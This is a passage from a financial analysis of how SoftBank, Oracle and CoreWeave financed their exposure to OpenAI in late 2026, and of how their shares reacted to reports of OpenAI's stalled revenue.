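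SoftBank still had to pay OpenAI $10 billion in July and another $10 billion in October, and to replace the bridge loan it had arranged in March. Between July and September it raised $56.5 billion, a company record, according to Observer.

| Source of the money | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Two-year bank loan | 11.9 |
| Bonds in foreign currencies | 11.1 |
| Loan tied to the value of OpenAI's preferred shares | 10.0 |
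| Contracts that bring in cash against its Intel shares | 7.4 |
| Bonds in Japan | 6.9 |
| Increase in the loan secured on Arm shares | 5.0 |
| Borrowing by its Vision Fund 2 | 4.2 |

In the spring, lenders had been reluctant to lend against OpenAI's shares, but in August SoftBank got the full $10 billion it had first wanted by promising cash collateral and its own guarantee. If OpenAI failed, these lenders could claim their money from SoftBank itself, unlike the lenders on the Arm loan.

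SoftBank found it easier to raise the two-year bank loan. It asked for $10 billion, and about 20 banks committed $11.87 billion, according to *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026). SoftBank was due to repay the last $25.9 billion of the bridge loan on 15 September. The new borrowing gave it more time to pay off what it owed.

Later that month SoftBank sold more than $11 billion of junk bonds, the largest corporate junk-bond sale ever, according to Wilkins. Bloomberg had reported that SoftBank might raise $10 billion to $20 billion. It used the proceeds for its last $10 billion payment to OpenAI. Its lenders were still willing to finance the investment, and its loan-to-value ratio remained below its own limit.

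Seventeen subsidiaries of SoftBank's energy company, SB Energy, signed leases with an OpenAI affiliate on 17 August for about 8 gigawatts of planned computing capacity, almost twice what Oracle agreed to develop in July 2025. Each lease has an initial term of 20 years. Until then, SoftBank had mainly risked the value of its stake in OpenAI. If SoftBank builds these sites, it will also depend on OpenAI to pay the rent, much as Oracle depends on OpenAI to pay for computing power.

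### The fall of 14 September

On Monday 14 September SoftBank's shares fell as much as 13% in Tokyo, slightly more than the 11% drop at their lowest point on 28 April. The weekend before, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had both urged AI companies to develop stronger models more slowly. AI shares fell around the world, and chipmakers' shares fell the most.

Companies need huge numbers of chips to train more capable models. If development slowed, they might order fewer, and Arm and OpenAI could both lose value. SoftBank had most of its money in those two companies and had borrowed heavily to keep it there.

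News of SoftBank's $11.87 billion loan came out the same day, and Stanciuc's headline mentions it alongside the fall. The worldwide selling of AI shares is a better explanation. The loan probably wasn't the main cause, because the banks had offered more than SoftBank asked for and SoftBank was about to repay a much larger loan. The extra debt may still have made SoftBank's shareholders more nervous.

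It was the steepest fall in SoftBank's shares since 17 July, the day after Oracle's dropped to $124.21. OpenAI had not reported missing a target in either case. A slowdown might even have made it easier for OpenAI to pay its existing bills, because it would have spent less on training new models. But its suppliers' shareholders were counting on OpenAI to order more computing power, and SoftBank's were counting on it to keep growing.

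## October to December 2026: OpenAI's revenue stalls and the shares fall again

On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, whereas news reports since August had put it at $68 billion. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 5.5%, while the Nasdaq composite fell 1.25%, according to Wheatley's *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (2026).

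The $68 billion and $50 billion figures count OpenAI's sales through partners differently, so the $18 billion gap doesn't mean OpenAI lost that much in sales. The $68 billion included its partners' gross revenue, to make it easier to compare with Anthropic's figures, while the $50 billion was net. Suppose a customer pays a partner $100 to use an OpenAI model, and the partner keeps $80 and passes on $20 (an invented split). OpenAI's revenue is $100 if counted gross and $20 if counted net, but it receives $20 in cash either way.

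The net figure matters more to Oracle and CoreWeave, because OpenAI can't pay its bills with money that its partners keep. Investors who relied on the $68 billion had overestimated OpenAI's income by more than a third. But OpenAI also told the prospective investors that its annualized revenue had grown 77% in the third quarter, which implies a rise of more than $20 billion from about $28 billion at the end of June. Oracle and CoreWeave shares still fell further than on 28 April, even after subtracting the fall in the index.

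### CoreWeave's bonds frighten its shareholders

On 13 October the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart on X showing that the yield on $1.25 billion of CoreWeave's bonds had briefly passed 15%. Elon Musk replied "Yikes". The next day CoreWeave's shares fell more than 15.5% and Oracle's 8.8%, according to Deutscher's *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns* (2026).

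A five-year bond that pays 9% a year yields 15% if it sells for about 80 cents on the dollar. Yields like that worry shareholders because CoreWeave needs to keep raising money to build data centers, and it would probably have to pay similar rates on new unsecured bonds.

CoreWeave fell almost three times as far that day as it had on 28 April, although there was no bad news about OpenAI and bond traders already knew the prices in the chart. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told employees that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally", and that the backlog "more than supports all of our debt obligations".

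CoreWeave's backlog was $104 billion in June, and it reportedly had about $50 billion of obligations. Comparing the two makes the company look stronger than it is, because backlog is revenue before costs, and CoreWeave has to pay for power, rent, interest and more chips out of it before it can repay its lenders. But Intrator was right that one chart was a poor reason to sell, and CoreWeave's shares rose almost 20% on 11 November after strong results.

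### SoftBank's loss and its worst day in two years

On 10 November, SoftBank reported a loss of about $7 billion for July to September. None of it came from writing down OpenAI, so it must have come from other investments and from costs such as interest. At the end of September, SoftBank valued its OpenAI shares at $99.6 billion and had paid $54.6 billion for them, according to Trading Center (2026).

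SoftBank's next big revaluation of its OpenAI stake was more likely to be a gain than a loss. By early December OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. It had originally wanted at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, but the lower valuation was still almost 50% above the $852 billion that SoftBank was using. If OpenAI completed the round, SoftBank could record a profit of very roughly $50 billion.

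On 20 November SoftBank's shares fell 14.5% to 3,025 yen, their worst day since August 2024, as traders sold technology shares heavily across Asia. The fall followed losses on Wall Street, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026). Tokyo Electron lost 7.1%, the chip equipment maker Lasertec lost 9.2%, and South Korea's main index lost 5.2%.

Investors had several reasons to be nervous that month. Swift reported in *Le Nikkei plonge de 3%* that the Democrats' landslide in the American midterm elections had raised fears of stricter AI regulation, and that Nvidia had problems with its leadership. Kyle Rodda, an analyst at Capital.com, thought the selling in October and November came from fears that AI companies were earning less from their products than investors had hoped.

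SoftBank fell about twice as far as Tokyo Electron, and its debt explains only a little of the difference. With net debt at 15.9% of its investments, a 10% fall in the investments would reduce its net asset value by about 12%. The day's fall cut SoftBank's market value by about 2.9 trillion yen, equal to a sixth of the value of its OpenAI stake. OpenAI released no new figures that day, so it's unlikely that investors cut their estimate of its value by a sixth. They probably also marked down Arm and demanded a bigger discount for holding SoftBank's shares.

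### Oracle calls its OpenAI contract "fully funded"

Oracle's shares fell 8.5% to $101.19 on the same day, their seventh loss in a row. They had lost 19.3% in a week, according to Ehsan's *Oracle Stock Is Now Down Almost 70% From its Peak* (2026). A minute after the market closed, Oracle posted a statement on X. Oracle said it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI" and was now "the first hyperscaler fully funded for this investment cycle". (A hyperscaler is a company that runs cloud data centers on a huge scale.)

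The second claim is less impressive than it sounds, because some companies never needed this kind of funding. Microsoft, for example, pays for its AI data centers with cash from its business.

Oracle had set out its plan at an investor day on 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). The money comes from several places:

- **Shares sold between June and August:** $20 billion.
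- **Shares sold in early November:** about $10 billion, at $116 each.
- **Notes sold in early November:** about $10 billion.
- **Suppliers:** Oracle also counts on "vendor financing", in which the companies that sell it equipment help to finance the purchase. It gave no amount in its statement.
- **Customers:** advance payments, and chips that some customers supply themselves.

Oracle promised to raise at most $20 billion more from the capital markets for its investments in fiscal years 2027 to 2030, half in shares and half in debt, according to Infobae's *Oracle asegura que tiene fondos para cumplir su contrato* (2026). The November sales reached that limit within weeks. If Oracle keeps its promise, existing shareholders won't be diluted further to fund these investments before the middle of 2030.

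The promise deserves some caution because Oracle said in February that it didn't expect to sell more bonds in 2026, then sold $10 billion of notes in November. The cap also leaves out vendor financing, which Oracle will normally have to repay like any other debt. If a data center costs more than planned, or OpenAI pays late, Oracle will have to borrow more from suppliers, cut other spending or break its promise.

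Oracle expects positive free cash flow in the second half of fiscal 2028, which runs from December 2027 to May 2028. It is aiming for more than $30 billion in fiscal 2029 and expects to pay for its own growth from then on.

Oracle was still some way from that in the quarter to August 2026, when its free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion after capital expenditure of $28.5 billion. Its operations therefore generated about $23 billion of cash in three months, almost as much as in the whole year to February. Its ordinary business can't have grown that fast, so customers' advance payments probably account for much of the increase. These payments reduce Oracle's need to borrow, but it still has to deliver the computing power later, when those customers will have less left to pay.

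The funding can't cover most of Oracle's future rent either. At the end of August, Oracle had about $288 billion of signed leases that hadn't started, up from $262 billion in February, according to 自由時報's *甲骨文股價重挫逾9％！OpenAI營收成長停滯，AI算力投資浮現債務風險* (2026). Those leases run for 15 to 19 years, compared with about five for the OpenAI contract.

The biggest question is whether OpenAI can pay. Oracle's backlog had grown to $664 billion by August, and about 45% of it depended on OpenAI, according to *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026). Dubitsky is a harsh critic of Oracle and thinks its debt deserves a deep junk rating, but his estimate implies about $299 billion from OpenAI, which matches the known size of its contract with Oracle.

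Oracle's cash-flow targets already include this money. If spread evenly, OpenAI's payments would be $60 billion in fiscal 2029. If OpenAI paid only half and Oracle's costs stayed the same, the missing $30 billion would wipe out nearly all the free cash flow Oracle is targeting that year.

Having the money to build could even increase Oracle's losses if OpenAI failed. Oracle will now probably finish everything it planned to build for OpenAI. A supplier that ran short of money halfway through would have to stop, leaving it with fewer empty buildings and idle chips if its customer couldn't pay.

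Investors were only slightly reassured. The shares rose as much as 3.3% in after-hours trading, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. Anyone who had bought new shares at $116 earlier that month was down almost 13% at that day's close, according to ABC Money's *Oracle says OpenAI deal is fully funded after final capital raise* (2026).

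### A judge lets the bondholders' suit go ahead

On 2 December Justice Andrew Borrok refused to dismiss the suit over the $18 billion of bonds Oracle sold in September 2025. The bondholders say Oracle hid its plans to borrow more and its "heavy dependence" on building data centers for OpenAI. Borrok didn't decide whether they are right, according to Ehsan's *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk* (2026).

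The argument about OpenAI looks stronger than the one about borrowing, because Oracle hadn't told investors how much of its backlog came from one customer. It had said the jump in its backlog came from "certain significant cloud contracts". Borrok reportedly wrote that Oracle "could not speak a half-truth" like this. The bondholders also don't have to prove that Oracle meant to mislead anyone, because the law they are suing under generally requires only an important misstatement or omission.

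The two sides will now exchange documents, which could make some details of the OpenAI contract public. Investors had been guessing since April whether OpenAI must pay for capacity it doesn't use, and what it would cost OpenAI to cancel. Oracle's shares fell just 1.9% to $107.18 on the day of the ruling.

News of another suit, in Delaware, came two days later. In it, a shareholder accuses Larry Ellison and Oracle's board of concealing the risks of the data center program (Corso, 2026, *Ellison, Oracle Board Accused Of Hiding AI Buildout Risks*).

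### The December report

On the evening of 3 December in New York, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets again ("the December report"). OpenAI had ended November with annualized revenue of $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, according to the Journal's text in Hindustan Times. Those figures put the outlook at about $62 billion, which means OpenAI had planned to grow by about a quarter in three months.

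The Journal's sources put much of the blame on the lackluster debut of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. Sales had surged after GPT-6 came out in September, but since then consumers and businesses had increased their spending less than OpenAI expected. Some of OpenAI's investors had become more worried about its finances. According to finanzen.at's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026), the company had also given up on listing its shares in 2026 and was considering 2027.

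This was in one respect more serious than the April report, because OpenAI's revenue had since stopped growing and investors now had a figure for how far it had missed its targets. In April nobody outside the company knew the size of the miss.

But OpenAI's revenue, at $50 billion, was still twice what it had been in April. To reach its revenue forecast for 2030, it now needed to grow about 54% a year, down from about 83% in April. Two months without growth had erased only part of the lead it had built over the summer.

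OpenAI also had more money. It said it ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. If that was all cash or easy to sell, and OpenAI burned cash as it had forecast early in the year, the money would last into 2028. That would cover the early payments on the Oracle contract but not the later, probably larger ones. If revenue stayed flat, the money would run out sooner. Meanwhile, OpenAI's compute commitments through the end of the decade had grown to about $750 billion.

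OpenAI replied that annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, advertising was "scaling rapidly", and it saw new opportunities in areas such as cybersecurity. None of this contradicts the Journal's report, which covered October and November. Advertising revenue was also still small. OpenAI put it at $3 billion a year, about 6% of the total, and 自由時報 reported in a headline that this figure was extrapolated from a single day.

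### The trading of 4 December

SoftBank's shares gained 9.2% on Thursday, after Reuters reported that OpenAI was in talks to put about 300 megawatts of its own AI chips in a data center run by SB Energy, according to *SoftBank-Aktie*. They rose as much as another 15.1% on Friday morning, then dropped to 10.3% below Thursday's close after the December report reached Tokyo in the middle of the trading day. It was SoftBank's widest one-day swing since March 2000.

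Sources disagree about how much the shares had fallen by the close, but the loss was almost certainly 7%. Swift reported that figure for Reuters, and Gosenheimer reported it for Dow Jones Newswires in *MÄRKTE ASIEN/OpenAI-Umsatzentwicklung schickt Börsen auf Talfahrt*. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) attributes the same figure to the Associated Press. A later article in *SoftBank-Aktie* gives a loss of 3.5%, citing Investing.com, but notes that others reported much larger losses.

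In New York, CoreWeave fell 12.2% to $47.94 and Oracle fell 9.4% to $97.52, its first close below $100 since May 2023, according to *KI-Beben an der Wall Street* (2026). That morning Steve Eisman, an investor known for betting against subprime mortgages before the 2008 crisis, had said that Oracle's dependence on OpenAI might be one of the worst business decisions ever made, according to Phillips (2026). Two weeks earlier, Wall Street analysts' average price target for Oracle had been $236, more than twice the market price.

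Lenders were also no longer treating Oracle as a safe borrower, although it still had an investment-grade rating. The price of insuring its debt for five years rose 21 basis points to a record of about 385, according to CNA. That implies a yearly chance of default of about 6.4%, compared with just under 3% on 28 April. Oracle's bond due in 2036 yielded 8.91%, not far below the 9.75% that CoreWeave had agreed to pay on its unsecured bonds in April.

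Most of this worry predated the December report. The insurance had already cost about 300 basis points on 12 November and about 364 the day before the report affected trading in New York. There was also no news that OpenAI had cancelled any of its contract with Oracle.

Investors had other bad news that day. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% after the news site Semafor reported that the chipmaker would probably file its quarterly accounts late, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had faced hostile questions in Congress the day before, partly about advanced chips that had ended up in China. The United States had unexpectedly lost 6,000 jobs in November, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week. Warnings that AI could soon break common forms of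 encryption had also unsettled markets.

The December report is still the best explanation for what happened to OpenAI's partners. SoftBank's shares reversed right after it, and Oracle and CoreWeave both fell further than Nvidia, even though Nvidia had the worst news of its own. Alphabet lost only 2.2% and Meta 0.3%.

But CoreWeave's ties to OpenAI can't explain its whole fall. Nebius and Iren, two other companies that run data centers for AI, also lost more than 11%. Investors seem to have sold such companies in general, much as they had during the scare over CoreWeave's bonds in October.

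### 28 April and 4 December compared

As before, the table subtracts the market index's fall from each company's fall. The American closing figures for December are from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes* (2026).

| | Index | Fall on 28 April | Market-adjusted | Fall on 4 December | Market-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Nasdaq composite | 4.05% | about 3.2 points | 9.44% | about 7.1 points |
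| CoreWeave | Nasdaq composite | 5.8% | about 4.9 points | 12.23% | about 9.9 points |
| SoftBank | Topix | 9.9% | about 10.9 points | 7.0% | about 5.3 points |

The market-adjusted falls at Oracle and CoreWeave were about twice as large in December. They may understate the effect of the OpenAI news, because that news helped pull the Nasdaq down by 2.4%. But Nvidia's troubles make it harder to say how much of December's falls was due to OpenAI.

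SoftBank's reaction in December looks only half as strong as in April because of when the news arrived. In April the news came out about an hour after trading began, so the day's fall captured nearly all of the reaction. In December the shares had gained up to 15.1% before the news, and they lost 19% from that peak to the close, far more than in April. Some of the morning's gain might have disappeared anyway, so the true effect was probably between 7% and 19%.

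CoreWeave's shares fell by a larger percentage in December mostly because they had already lost so much value. The market-adjusted fall was worth about $3 billion on both days, assuming the company had roughly 550 million shares in December. That was about 5% of the stock's value in April, but almost 10% in December, when the stock was worth half as much. CoreWeave's debt had meanwhile grown from about $30 billion to more than $45 billion. Shareholders' equity was therefore a smaller part of the company's total value, so any fall in that total would take a larger percentage off the shares.

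Oracle's loss in market value grew in dollars too, from about $15 billion after the market adjustment to about $24 billion. Suppose again that investors feared only that OpenAI would pay nothing, and that Oracle could replace half the money. To explain this loss, the chance of non-payment would have had to rise by 16 percentage points overnight, compared with 10 in April. That still seems too much for OpenAI, which had $130 billion, even though it had stopped growing. But a late or partial payment would now do more damage than in April, because Oracle's credit rating had been cut by one notch and it had promised to raise no more money from the markets and signed more leases.

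The mood was also worse than in April. The Nasdaq had just closed at a record then, and investors who bought Oracle or CoreWeave shares after the fall soon made money. By December shareholders had been through two months of falls and a week-long recovery. Hebe Chen, an analyst at Vantage Global Prime, said the December report had "reopened a wound that the market has barely had time to heal".

Anthropic had listed its shares in November, and they rose 4.1% on 4 December. This supports the view that OpenAI was losing customers to a rival, rather than that demand for AI was falling. If so, another company might need the computing power that OpenAI couldn't afford. But AMD and Broadcom, which sell chips to much of the industry, each fell about 8%. As in April, investors weren't confident that a rival's gains would make up for what OpenAI's suppliers might lose.
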